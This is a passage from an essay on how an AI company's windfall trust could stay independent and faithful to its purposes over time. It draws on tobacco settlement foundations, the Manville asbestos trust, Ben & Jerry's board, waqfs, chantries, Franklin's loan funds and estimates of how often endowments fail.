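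The companies had no seats on the board. Attorneys general, governors and state legislators each chose two of the eleven directors, and those six chose the other five. But the settlement provided for at least two meetings a year between the attorneys general, the foundation's directors and three people from each company. It also required the foundation's advertising to be about the "addictiveness, health effects, and social costs" of tobacco. It banned the advertising from including any "personal attack on, or vilification of" a person or company, but did not define either term.

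This was awkward, because research had found that rebellious teenagers, the ones most likely to start smoking, responded best to ads about how tobacco companies manipulated people. The foundation built its "truth" campaign around that finding. In one television ad, two young people with megaphones stand outside a tobacco company's headquarters and feed its research reports into a giant shredder. In a radio ad, a dog walker phones the tobacco company Lorillard and offers to sell it dog urine, since cigarettes contain urea.

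Lorillard announced that it would sue. The foundation went to court first, asking for a ruling that Lorillard could not sue because the foundation had never signed the settlement, according to California Healthline's *American Legacy Foundation Files Suit Against Lorillard to Preserve ‘Truth’ Anti-Smoking Ads*. The Delaware judges held in 2006 that the states had bound the foundation to the settlement's terms when they created it, so a company that funded it could sue over a breach. But the foundation won the case because the judges found that the ads were not "vilification" or a "personal attack" in the plain meaning of the words.

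The litigation lasted more than four years, and the foundation's main income ran out partway through. According to Chief Marketer, a defeat could have closed the foundation. An AI windfall trust under a similar ban might win too, but its trustees could still decide that a report blaming the company for job losses was not worth four years in court.

The campaign seems to have worked. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues, in the *American Journal of Public Health* in 2005, used national surveys of pupils aged about 13 to 18 to compare media markets where the ads had aired often with markets where they had aired less. Smoking among these pupils fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002. The researchers attributed about 22% of the fall to the campaign, which is 1.6 percentage points, or roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers. The foundation's president co-wrote the paper, and the ads did not reach different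 markets at random, so the true effect could be smaller. Even so, estimates of how much good a fund did against its payers' interests are rare.

The foundation also survived the end of the payments because it had invested much of its early income. It still runs campaigns against smoking and vaping.

### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In September 2017 Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro cigarettes outside the United States, promised about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, though no court had ordered it to. The foundation's first president, Derek Yach, had helped develop the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. The founding terms gave the company no say over the research agenda and left the foundation free to publish its findings. On paper, the foundation was more independent than Legacy.

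The company made most of its money from cigarettes, but it was also investing heavily in heated-tobacco devices that it hoped smokers would switch to. The foundation's mandate, to end smoking partly through less harmful alternatives, suited that plan. The company did not need to interfere, because honest researchers following the mandate might still produce work that helped it. An AI company could do the same by funding a trust to "help people adapt to AI", which would sound generous and also create customers.

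Within weeks of its launch, the World Health Organization said it would not work with the foundation and urged governments not to either. In early 2018 the deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada said they would not take the foundation's money. Researchers at the University of Bath later found from its 2018 tax return that it had spent more on communications than on research grants that year.

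It is hard to say how well the independence terms would have held, because the boycott kept away most of the people who could have tested them. The critics had good reason to boycott, since tobacco companies had spent decades using research institutes to spread doubt about smoking. But a boycott also hurts the fund, which then has to recruit from the people still willing to work with it. AI companies don't have the tobacco industry's reputation, but a trust that depended on one widely disliked company could have the same trouble.

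Philip Morris International reduced its pledge to the foundation in 2020. In 2023 it made a final payment of $122.5 million, about a quarter of what the original pledge would have paid from 2024 to 2029, and the two sides ended the agreement. The foundation said it would take no more tobacco money, and in 2024 it changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking. It became independent by accepting much less than it had been promised, and could do so only because the company agreed.

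### The Manville asbestos trust

Johns-Manville, the largest American maker of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. Its assets still exceeded its ordinary debts, but it expected an enormous number of lawsuits from people whom asbestos had made ill. The reorganisation plan took effect in 1988 and set up a trust to pay them. Victims had to claim from the trust instead of suing the company. In return, the trust received insurance money, the company's bonds, a right to part of its future profits, and shares that could eventually amount to 80% of the company.

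Most of this could be turned into cash only over time, because the bonds paid out over decades and the trust could not quickly sell half of a company without driving down the price. The planners had expected at most about 100,000 claims over the trust's whole life, but more than 150,000 people filed in its first few years. The trust paid the early claims in full, at higher average amounts than the planners had assumed. By 1990 it had almost no cash left, and a federal judge, Jack Weinstein, halted payments.

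After several years of litigation, a new plan in 1995 let the trust pay 10% of each claim's value. The trust cut the rate to 5% in 2001, and the rate has since risen and fallen but stayed far below what was originally promised. If two people had the same disease and the same $100,000 claim, one who settled in 1989 would have received $100,000 and one who settled in 2002 would have received $5,000.

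The shares eventually paid off. Berkshire Hathaway bought Johns Manville in 2001 for about $2 billion, and the trust received about $1.5 billion in cash for its roughly three-quarters stake. Congress had already written a version of the model into bankruptcy law in 1994. Funding the trust with the wrongdoer's shares was reasonable, because a trust that accepted only the cash available in 1988 would have missed the company's recovery. The mistake was promising full payment from assets the trust could not yet spend.

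A trust holding an AI company's shares could easily make the same mistake. If the Eight Billion Fund had $100 billion in shares and $2 billion in cash, and began by promising $10 billion a year, it would have to sell shares in a hurry or break the promise within months. An impartial mandate should also treat people in 2070 as well as people in 2036. The Manville trust did badly at treating later claimants as well as earlier ones, even though no trustee was disloyal.

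A fund that owns the company paying it also comes to depend on that company's success. Once the asbestos victims owned most of Johns Manville, they needed it to prosper. That did little harm, because the company had stopped selling asbestos. An AI company in 2040 might still be causing the harm its trust exists to make up for. If it could raise its profits by replacing workers faster or by lobbying against taxes in poor countries, a trust funded by its shares would gain from either.

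### Ben & Jerry's inside Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield started their ice-cream company in Vermont in 1978 and used it to promote progressive causes. By 1999 its share price had fallen by almost half from its peak, and in 2000 Unilever bought it. Ben & Jerry's directors insisted on conditions, which *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes in detail. Unilever would fill two of the 11 board seats. The other nine would go to independent directors, who would choose their own successors and whom Unilever could not remove.

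The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and it could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever kept everything else, including finance, operations and the choice of chief executive, who controlled the staff and the website. Unilever also paid $5 million to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charitable arm, and promised at least $1.1 million a year for charity over the next ten years, according to van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*. By 2025 the foundation was getting about $5 million a year.

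This worked for two decades. When the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Vermont in 2008, the board objected that it would damage the local economy, and Unilever dropped the plan. The directors and Unilever had other arguments, and the directors sometimes considered suing, but the two sides settled these disputes in private.

In July 2021 the company announced that its ice cream would no longer be sold in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel since the 1980s, and the company would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a sentence saying that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not agreed to that and told NBC News so the same day.

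Israel's supporters were outraged. At least half a dozen American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value very quickly, though they note that it published disappointing results in the same period. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) gives a loss of $20 to $26 billion over the following months. Some of that loss was probably unrelated to the ice cream dispute, since investors also disliked Unilever's failed bid for a consumer-health business in January 2022.

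In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the right to sell Ben & Jerry's indefinitely in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The board sued a few days after the deal closed, and a judge declined to block the deal while the case went on. They settled that December, with Unilever promising, among other things, $5 million for human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. Unilever had to approve her choices but could not unreasonably withhold its consent. It rejected her first choices, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. The board sued again in November 2024, claiming that Unilever had also blocked its statements about Gaza. Unilever denied the claims.

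Unilever next cut off the foundation's money in June 2025, saying the trustees were resisting an audit. In December it finished moving its ice-cream brands into a separate firm, the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years they had already served, which removed Mittal and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports Magnum's accusation that Mittal was "abusive". The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026) alleges that a Unilever executive had threatened to get rid of the board.

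In August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed most of the second lawsuit. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), he held that the merger agreement did not let the independent directors sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They could still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue over missed payments. The directors responsible for protecting the mission therefore had broad formal powers but a very narrow right to enforce them. Trusts can have the same gap, which is why attorneys general and named enforcers are so important to them.

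### Whether the guardians defeated themselves

Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard, call people like the independent directors "self-appointed mission guardians". Other scholars worry that such guardians will do too little, because founders, investors and staff with shares will all press them to put profit first. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but in light of this history they think the danger of guardians doing too much is underrated.

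Fried and Reiter argue that "benefiting society" is so open-ended that nobody can measure it well enough to reward a guardian for achieving it, as a company rewards managers with shares. Investors cannot dismiss the guardians either. With power, no boss and no measurable target, guardians may pursue a cause in a way that hurts investors and also sets back the cause, which the two call "double trouble". The Ben & Jerry's directors wanted their ice cream out of the West Bank, but Zinger, whose licence had been due to expire, ended up with permanent rights. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss its chief executive in 2023. They expect few firms to install such guardians again without an override like Anthropic's, which lets a large majority of its investors change the trust that appoints most of its directors.

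They also think the directors had departed from their mandate. The founding documents listed priorities such as sustainable farming and opposition to a growth hormone for cows, and described the mission as "nonpartisan". On this view, a self-perpetuating board had drifted for 20 years until its chair's own cause became the company's. The directors could reply that the documents also mentioned eliminating injustice in "international communities" and allowed the mission to evolve, and that their decision was unanimous. Van den Hoek points out that the agreement had no guidelines for resolving such a conflict. Both readings are plausible, which reflects poor drafting more than bad faith on either side.

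The main reply to Fried and Reiter is that the directors failed because Unilever could overrule them. Zinger got his permanent rights from Unilever, against the board's wishes. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that the model worked, citing more than $70 million in giving through the foundation, and that its owners then dismantled it. Van den Hoek blames more than the override. She concludes that selling the company in 2000 "sealed its fate", because whoever owns a company ultimately shapes it. In 2025, before Magnum's changes, she still found the board's guaranteed majority "surprisingly resilient" and far more effective than the contract's promises.

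One way to separate the two explanations is to imagine that Unilever had been unable to make the 2022 deal. Zinger's licence would have run out that December. Israeli law apparently did not allow him to sell in Israel while refusing customers in the settlements, so the directors would have had to leave Israel altogether or find a way round the law. They would then largely have got what they wanted, but Unilever's shareholders would still have suffered. So of the two harms, only the harm to the mission depended on the override.

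I think that makes the reply the stronger argument for a windfall trust, whose trustees would have no duty to the company's shareholders. But Fried and Reiter rightly point out, as the reply does not, that the directors knew Unilever controlled the staff, the money and the legal department, and started a fight they had no means of winning. A footnote in the paper suggests that the directors either misunderstood the limits of their power or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. Trustees of the Eight Billion Fund could make the same error by publicly condemning the company a month before its annual payment was due.

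There is little data, since Fried and Reiter count three firms with guardians of this kind. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the Ben & Jerry's disputes. Their theory also fits a windfall trust less well than an AI company. The Ben & Jerry's directors had to share control of a business, and almost any decision about the brand affected Unilever's profits. Trustees who only spend money that is already theirs would have far fewer occasions to hurt the payer, and the payer would have fewer ways to stop them.

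### What the payer kept

| Fund | How the money came | Limits on speech | Reliance on the payer | How it ended, or could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Legacy Foundation | Large payments for five years, smaller ones for nine | No "vilification" or "personal attack" | Later payments depended on the payers' market share | A formula stopped the payments; the foundation lives on its savings |
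| Foundation for a Smoke-Free World | A yearly pledge, then a final lump sum | Formally free to publish | One company supplied nearly all the money | The company and the foundation agreed to part |
| Manville trust | Insurance cash, bonds and shares | None of note | Most of its wealth was in the payer's shares | Only with a court's approval |
| Ben & Jerry's board and foundation | $5 million at the start, then yearly gifts | The owner's chief executive controlled the website | The payer owned the company | The owner rewrote the bylaws |

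Money paid up front was the most secure. Legacy kept what it had already received, and its savings have outlasted every later dispute. The funds that relied on continuing payments all lost some of them, Legacy through a formula, Smoke-Free World through renegotiation and Ben & Jerry's through a decision by its owner. A trust should therefore be ready to accept a smaller sum if it comes early. Suppose the company offers the Eight Billion Fund either $30 billion now or $5 billion a year for ten years. If each payment after the first has an 80% chance of arriving, provided the previous one did, the yearly payments would total about $22 billion on average, rather than the promised $50 billion.

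A company asked to pay early may not have the money yet. It can instead hand over shares before it has any profits, and shares can recover from a very low point, as the Manville trust's did. But holding shares exposes the fund to a single firm, so the cash has to cover the first years of spending and the trustees need to be free to sell.

Legacy's gag clause did less damage than its funding clause, though it might have done more with less stubborn directors or a less sympathetic court. A payer that controls a fund's staff can silence the fund without a gag clause. The Ben & Jerry's board, for example, had the right to speak but no access to its own company's website. If a company insists on limiting what a fund can say, a ban on false statements would be much safer than a ban on "vilification", because a judge can check whether a statement is false.

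Each fund's outside backers also seem to have mattered. Legacy had the 46 attorneys general who negotiated the deal, and one of them, Vermont's William Sorrell, chaired its board while the appeal was pending, according to On the Media's *The Truth Hurts*. The Manville trust had a bankruptcy court. Ben & Jerry's directors had a contract with Unilever and a narrow right to sue on it. These cases were not a planned experiment, and some of the difference comes from bargaining power, since tobacco companies facing 46 states were in a weaker position than Unilever was in 2000. An AI company is likely to accept the best terms for the fund when it needs something from a government, such as merger approval, and the government should get the money before it gives the approval.

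A payer may also find it easier to replace a board's members than to abolish the board. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reported that in late August 2026 Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and a plan to replace its foundation entirely. A spokesperson said the appointments gave the company the right governance under the merger agreement, but Cohen said they were improper. The board still exists and has its old responsibilities, and a customer reading the label could not tell that every independent director had changed. Similarly, the Eight Billion Fund's mandate could keep the word "impartially" while a payer replaced the people who apply it.

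## Endowments over centuries and how often they fail

Ben & Jerry's independent directors held their seats for about 25 years, but a perpetual fund has to last far longer. Some endowments have outlived their founders by centuries. The best known include the Islamic waqfs, the English chantries and two loan funds that Benjamin Franklin left to Boston and Philadelphia.

### A thousand years of waqfs

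A *waqf* is a trust under Islamic law. Its founder gives up property, traditionally land or buildings, and the income pays for a stated service forever. A manager, the *mutawalli*, runs it under the supervision of a local judge. *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (Kuran 2001) dates the legal form to the middle of the eighth century. By the end of the 18th century, about 20,000 Ottoman waqfs together had an income equal to roughly a third of the empire's revenue. They supported mosques, hospitals, inns and at least one lighthouse, and their soup kitchens in Istanbul fed up to 30,000 people a day.

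Kuran argues that many waqf founders cared more about protecting their property than about charity. A sultan short of money could seize a rich man's land, but seizing a waqf made him look impious. So a rich man could put his land into a waqf, appoint himself manager on a good salary, name his relatives to succeed him and spend part of the income on the public. In a study of Turkish waqfs founded in the 18th century, 7% served only the founder's family, 18% were purely charitable and 75% mixed the two.

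A company that paid into a windfall trust to avoid regulation would be making a similar bargain, and the waqf version did produce real benefits. A Jewish traveller in the 1640s spent most nights between Egypt and Istanbul at inns that waqfs kept open to people of every faith. Waqfs were probably protected from confiscation partly because 80 to 90% of founders in 18th-century Turkey belonged to the ruling class, so the officials who might have confiscated them had their own families' money in them.

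Once a waqf existed, even its founder could not normally change its purpose, a rule that Kuran calls "static perpetuity". If the founder had said that a farm should grow cabbages, the manager could not plant apple trees. In 1789 the manager of a large charitable complex in Jerusalem decided against hiring a money changer, whom some of the staff wanted, because the founder had not provided for one 237 years earlier. If a purpose failed altogether, the law redirected the income to the poor, so no judge had to guess what the founder would have preferred. The standard Ottoman deed also listed operational changes that a manager could make, but he could normally use the list only once.

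Managers profited both under these rules and by breaking them. They commonly took 10 to 15% of a family waqf's income, and some deeds let them keep what remained after the stated expenses, which encouraged them to interpret those expenses narrowly. A manager might swap the waqf's good farm for his uncle's poor one and bribe a judge to approve it. The law limited most leases to one year and land leases to three, but managers evaded these limits by signing long contracts that lapsed for a few days and then resumed. After a few generations, the tenants' families claimed to own the property.

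Vague wording made capture easier. The wife of Suleiman the Magnificent founded the Jerusalem complex in 1552 for "the poor and the humble" and for devout Muslims living near the holy places, so almost any Muslim in greater Jerusalem could qualify. By the 18th century some of the area's richest families drew an income from it, and an Ottoman governor had got himself onto the payroll. The government in Istanbul trimmed the list of recipients several times, but each time the managers went back to adding prosperous people. Payments to the rich would satisfy a mandate to help "all people" just as easily.

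A later type, the cash waqf, lent out money and spent the interest. Its founder often fixed the interest rate in the deed. When market rates rose, the managers of some cash waqfs in Bursa borrowed the money themselves and lent it to moneylenders in Ankara and Istanbul at a profit. Only about a fifth of cash waqfs lasted more than a century.

Other historians think waqfs were more flexible than this. In Algiers, the managers of a waqf for Mecca and Medina had the power to sell and exchange its property, and between the 17th and 19th centuries they used it to enlarge the endowment. Kuran accepts such cases but replies that many managers would not have attempted a change that might end in a lawsuit, and that changes nobody attempted left no record. The Algiers case also partly supports him, because its managers already had this power, and the law presumed that a founder who had not mentioned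 it had refused it.

For centuries, waqfs (Islamic endowments) were difficult to confiscate. In the 250 years before the Ottoman conquest of Egypt in 1517, at least six Egyptian rulers tried to take major waqfs, and judges stopped most of the attempts. In the 1470s Sultan Mehmed II took scores of waqfs and hundreds of their villages, but the reaction was so strong that his son gave the land back. This protection failed in the 19th century. Egypt nationalised its waqf lands in 1812, and from 1839 an Ottoman ministry controlled the empire's waqfs and diverted their income to new palaces, streetcars and foreign debt.

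Kuran thinks the rigid rules contributed to this because they led managers to break the law routinely, and the corruption deprived waqfs of the public respect that had once protected them. Kuran (2013), in *Institutional Roots of Authoritarian Rule in the Middle East*, adds that each waqf had to provide its service on its own, so waqfs could not form lasting political coalitions. But governments also needed money, reforming officials wanted to weaken the clergy, and European creditors wanted to be repaid, so flexible waqfs might have met the same end.

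### The English chantries

For most of the time between the fall of Rome and the Reformation, the Church played a large part in providing Europe's public services, according to Broadstreet's *Religion and Political Economy in History (Part III)*. In England some of this work depended on chantries, endowments that paid priests to sing masses to shorten the founder's time in purgatory. Some chantry priests also taught local children.

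A statute of 1545 let Henry VIII take over chantries, and a second dissolved them in 1547, under his Protestant son Edward VI. The 1547 statute condemned their purpose as superstition and promised better uses for the money, such as schools and help for the poor. More than 2,000 chantries and chapels disappeared. The Crown sold much of the land, partly to pay for war, but kept some of the schools open. The historian A. F. Leach complained in the 1890s that many of these schools had lost their land and received a fixed yearly payment instead, which inflation eroded.

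The chantry priests were still doing what the founders had paid for when Parliament decided it was worthless and dissolved the chantries. No wording in a deed could have prevented this, because a statute overrides a deed. A future government that came to see payments to foreigners as a betrayal of its own unemployed could do the same to a windfall trust, even if the trust had always followed its mandate.

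### Franklin's two loan funds

Benjamin Franklin, who died in April 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young married tradesmen at 5% interest and relend as they repaid. He calculated that each £1,000 would become £131,000 after a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the other £31,000 for another hundred years, which he calculated would produce £4,061,000. His will, as ExplorePAHistory reproduces it, gave £1,061,000 of that to the people of Boston and £3 million to the state, "not presuming to carry my views farther". Philadelphia's fund had similar terms.

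At the old exchange rate of $4.44 to the pound, Franklin's two funds should have reached about $36 million together. The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Franklin bankrolled 200 years of small business loans* reports that in 1990 Boston had just over $4.6 million and Philadelphia $2.3 million, together less than a fifth of the projection. It attributes the shortfall to defaults, incompetence, missing records and "plain old graft".

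Most of Philadelphia's shortfall dates from the first century. Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?* reports that the fund held $172,350 in 1907, which implies growth of about 3.2% a year since Franklin's death. The city gave $133,076 of it to the Franklin Institute, a science museum. The remaining $39,000 or so grew by about 5% a year until 1990, almost exactly the rate Franklin had assumed, but from a much smaller base than he had planned.

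Franklin's money survived better than its purpose. Factories replaced the workshops of his day, and fewer young people became the kind of independent tradesman he had in mind. Boston gave up on the loans and invested the money. Franklin had put the fund partly in the hands of town officers called selectmen, but the city abolished their office in 1822. According to the City of Boston's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*, a court appointed nine managers to replace them in 1904, including the mayor and eight others whose successors the court would choose.

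When the 200 years were up, Philadelphia at first planned to spend its $520,000 share on promoting tourism, but later chose to train young people in trades instead. Boston's money went to a technical college that already had Franklin's name. Woltman (1990), in *Benjamin Franklin's 'Penny Saved' Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities*, treated both uses as a fair reading of Franklin's wishes, and they probably were. But Philadelphia changed its plan only under pressure from newspapers and angry citizens, who took an interest because the donor was Benjamin Franklin.

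### The case against perpetuity

Turgot, a French official who later ran the king's finances, attacked perpetual endowments in an article for the *Encyclopédie* in 1757. He argued that founders cannot pass their enthusiasm on to the people who run their institutions centuries later, and that even a sensible purpose becomes useless as needs change. If everyone who had ever lived still had a tomb, he wrote, the living would have to dig up the tombs to grow food. He concluded that the state could abolish or redirect old foundations. In 1789 the revolutionary assembly put the French Church's property at the nation's disposal.

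The philosopher John Stuart Mill made a more moderate case in essays of 1833 and 1869. He saw no reason to let a person's wishes on one particular day govern property for centuries, since that person might well have changed his mind. He thought the state should respect a founder's terms for about as long as a sensible person can foresee, and then be free to revise them. Sir Arthur Hobhouse, a lawyer who had helped reform England's endowed schools, was harsher in *The Dead Hand* (1880). He thought property should always have a living owner who could decide how best to use it.

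Julius Rosenwald, who built up the American retailer Sears, Roebuck, had close experience of large foundations. In a 1929 article he argued that trustees of perpetual funds become timid and bureaucratic and hoard capital while people go without. He also expected later generations to be richer and able to meet their own needs.

Turgot, Mill and Hobhouse all assume that a living authority will use the money better than the dead founder would. The history of the chantries and waqfs gives little support to that assumption. The authority would also be national, so it would have the same reason as an elected attorney general to favour its own voters. Mill himself defended endowments because they can pay for things that neither customers nor voters currently want, which often include help for foreigners.

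Rosenwald's optimism about later generations may prove right on average but wrong for the people a windfall trust is meant to help. If AI takes over most paid work, someone born in 2060 with no shares and no wages could be poorer than her grandparents. His point about timid trustees is much harder to answer, because outside enforcers can sue trustees who steal, but a court cannot make dull trustees care about their work.

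Klausner (2003), in *When Time Isn't Money*, disputes some critics' argument that foundations should pay out faster because a dollar given in 20 years is worth less than a dollar given today. A foundation invests the dollar in the meantime and will have more than a dollar to give. The timing of worthwhile opportunities matters more. Klausner cites Bill Gates's statement that his foundation would pay to distribute an AIDS vaccine even if that used up its entire $24 billion endowment. With no such vaccine yet available, the foundation was spending about 5% a year, the legal minimum.

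### Funds that plan to close

Rosenwald followed his own advice by telling the trustees of his fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death. The fund helped build about 5,000 schools for Black children in the rural South. Rosenwald died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948.

John Olin gave his trustees a similar deadline because he was worried about the Ford Foundation, and his own foundation closed in 2005, 23 years after he died. It had paid for a great deal of conservative legal scholarship, and there is little sign that it strayed from his views. But a fund with a 1% yearly risk of straying has a 79% chance of staying faithful for 23 years with no special precautions, so Olin's success is weaker evidence for end dates than his admirers suggest.

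The Gates Foundation has set a closing date for a different reason. Its founders had planned for it to close several decades after their deaths. In May 2025 Gates announced that it would instead spend more than $200 billion over 20 years and close at the end of 2045, because he thought the problems it works on were too urgent to wait.

An end date gives a trust less time to drift from its purposes, and it leaves no large fund for a later government to seize. But it does little to prevent early capture, and trustees might bend the rules to keep their jobs as the date approaches. It also suits a single gift better than a windfall trust, which might receive payments for decades. The rules could instead require the trust to spend each payment within, say, 20 years, so that money received in 2035 would be gone by 2055. The institution would still grow old, so this rule would do more to protect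 the money than to keep the board faithful.

### Estimates of the yearly risk

Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, have asked whether donors should give now or invest and give more later. The answer depends partly on how likely a fund is to be lost in the meantime. *Investing to Give*, from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their donations, concluded that investing for ten years would do more good than giving at once in about 70% of cases. Of its main factors, it gave the least weight to the loss of funds or values, since a well-designed fund could mostly prevent this, for example if the law required it to give its money to charities. That is a very low bar for a windfall trust, because trustees could meet it while moving the poorest countries' money to their local university hospital.

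Hoeijmakers (2020), in *The case for investing to give later*, considered seven factors, including drift and expropriation, and also favoured investing, at least for the typical donor he had in mind. He thought it plausible that a fund's returns would outweigh both risks and give it a growing share of the world economy.

*Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* (Dickens, 2020) uses a rate of 0.5% a year for drift and expropriation together. The figure comes from the economist Philip Trammell, who took what he called a "cursory look" at foundations and other institutions of the past thousand years that had clear values and were meant to last. Dickens found some support in Anders Sandberg's estimate that a nation has a 0.5% chance each year of ceasing to exist. For individual donors, Dickens puts drift at about 10% a year, based on surveys of people who had pledged to give part of their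 income.

Dickens's figure for nationwide expropriation alone rests on better data. Of 23 major countries between 1900 and 2018, only Russia and China seized private assets wholesale, both after communist revolutions. That is a rate of about 0.07% per country per year, or 0.05% when weighted by stock market size. Dickens considers doubling the weighted rate to 0.1% to cover governments that single out one owner, though he suspects this would be too high. He may be right for an ordinary investor, but 0.1% looks too low for a windfall trust, which would be rich, famous and obliged to send money abroad.

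In *Reverse-Engineering the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, Dickens instead starts from the rate at which people in general discount the future and adjusts it for how philanthropists differ from them. This method has the advantage of using real market data. But if the risk he is trying to estimate is only half a percentage point, a small error in the starting rate could be larger than the risk itself.

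Danish companies provide much larger samples. Denmark has more than 1,300 industrial foundations, about 400 of which own companies, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*. They include the foundations behind the shipping group Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. These foundations are nonprofits, and their charters usually make preserving the company their main goal. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) estimates that about 30% of foundation-owned Danish firms survived past 40 years, against 10% of other Danish firms. Its estimates of survival at each age also use data from firms that were still operating when the data ended.

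Part of this gap comes from how the firms are chosen. A founder typically hands over the shares about 30 years after starting the business, so weak firms die before a foundation can own them. Thomsen and colleagues therefore also compared firms that had survived to age 30. By age 60, 30% of the foundation-owned firms had gone, compared with 80% of the others. Foundation-owned firms also seemed somewhat less likely to close than family firms of similar size and profitability, but that difference was not statistically significant. Because the study measures whether companies survived, it is good evidence that a board can keep a promise to hold on to a business for decades, but a promise to help everybody impartially is harder to keep and to check.

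### What a small yearly risk adds up to

These estimates fit a simple model in which the fund has the same chance, *h*, of being lost each year and never recovers once lost. The chance that it is still faithful after *t* years is then (1 − *h*)^*t*. With a risk of 1% a year, the fund has about a 61% chance of being faithful after 50 years. With 2%, the chance is 36% after 50 years and 13% after 100.

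If a fifth of cash waqfs lasted a century, solving (1 − *h*)^100 = 0.2 gives an annual failure rate *h* of about 1.6%.

| Evidence | What counts as failure | Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major countries, 1900 to 2018 (Dickens) | The state seizes private assets nationwide | 0.05% | 98% | 95% |
| Long-lived institutions (Trammell) | The institution ends or abandons its values | 0.5% | 78% | 61% |
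| Danish foundation-owned firms aged 30 to 60 | The firm closes | 1.2% | 55% | 30% |
| Ottoman cash waqfs | The waqf ends | 1.6% | 45% | 20% |
| Other Danish firms aged 30 to 60 | The firm closes | 5.2% | 7% | 0.5% |

Investment growth can make up for a lot of risk. Suppose a fund starts with $100 billion, earns 4% a year after inflation, spends nothing for a century, and has a 2% chance each year of ceasing to be faithful to its purposes. After the century it has a 13% chance of still being faithful, in which case it holds about $5 trillion. The expected amount of faithful money is therefore about $670 billion, nearly seven times the starting sum, even though there is an 87% chance that the fund is no longer faithful.

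A windfall trust that spent the 4% it earned each year, or $4 billion, would pay out about $196 billion faithfully on average before it was lost. If it instead closed after 20 years, it could spend about $7.4 billion a year, and about $120 billion in total would be spent faithfully on average. The perpetual fund's average is much higher, but it depends on the few cases in which the fund lasts for centuries. In the median case, the perpetual fund stays faithful for 34 years and spends $136 billion. The 20-year fund has a two-in-three chance of spending its whole $147 billion as intended. Trustees might therefore choose the 20-year fund if they cared more about avoiding failure than about the average.

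The perpetual fund's advantage disappears as the risk rises. At a 4% yearly risk, the same as its return, it would spend about $96 billion faithfully on average, less than it could have given away on the first day. Dickens uses a model by the mathematician Frank Ramsey to derive a spending rule from the risk. If each doubling of spending does the same amount of extra good, the best share of the fund to spend each year equals the total yearly risk of losing it, so a 2% risk would mean spending 2% a year.

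### Why the risk is probably not constant

The Danish firms do not fail at a constant rate. If only 30% of foundation-owned firms last 40 years, they fail at an average rate of about 3% a year, but between the ages of 30 and 60 the rate is 1.2%. Institutions that survive their early decades seem to become safer, perhaps because the badly designed ones have already failed. Dickens suggests that the rate of drift might also fall as institutions learn how to preserve themselves.

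When a trust's yearly risk of failure is uncertain, using a single average rate makes long survival look rarer than it is. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 4%. The average, 2.25%, would give a 10% chance of lasting a century. But the chance is 61% at the lower rate and 2% at the higher one, so the correct figure is the average of those two chances, about 31%. A fund that has lasted 100 years is therefore probably one of the safer ones.

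Other considerations suggest the numbers are too optimistic. A quick survey of the past thousand years will tend to miss institutions that failed early. Many survivors also lasted by changing. A commenter on Dickens's essay pointed out that the Catholic Church promotes quite different things today than it did in the 11th century. An estimate that counts the Church as a survivor measures how often institutions die but leaves out how often they drift from their original purposes.

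Drift may be gradual. In the Eight Billion Fund, the poorest countries' share of spending fell from 70% to 15% in 35 years, but there was no single year in which the trust was lost. The share fell by an average of about 4.3% a year, a faster rate than any of the institutional estimates above except the one for ordinary Danish firms. A survival study would count the fund as a success because it was still open in 2070.

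The risks to different funds are also not independent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested setting up several windfall trusts in different countries. If ten trusts each faced an independent 2% yearly risk of failure, the chance that at least one would still be faithful after a century would be about 76%, compared with 13% for a single trust. The average amount of faithful money would stay the same, but total failure would be much less likely. But Parliament dissolved more than 2,000 chantries with one statute, and the Ottoman ministry took charge of thousands of waqfs at once. Ten trusts under one government, or with trustees from the same few universities, would offer protection much closer to that of one trust than to that of ten independent ones.

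The most serious problem with investing and waiting is that the risk may grow with the fund. The $670 billion average above assumes that a trust with $5 trillion is no more likely to attract politicians than one with $100 billion, although $5 trillion is more than almost any government spends in a year. Waqfs controlled something like a third of the Ottoman Empire's productive land by the end of the 18th century, which had drawn the attention of governments chronically short of money. Once the yearly risk exceeds the rate of return, further growth reduces the amount the trust can expect to spend faithfully. A trust that spent its income each year would stay smaller and be less worth seizing.

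## Public wealth funds under changing governments

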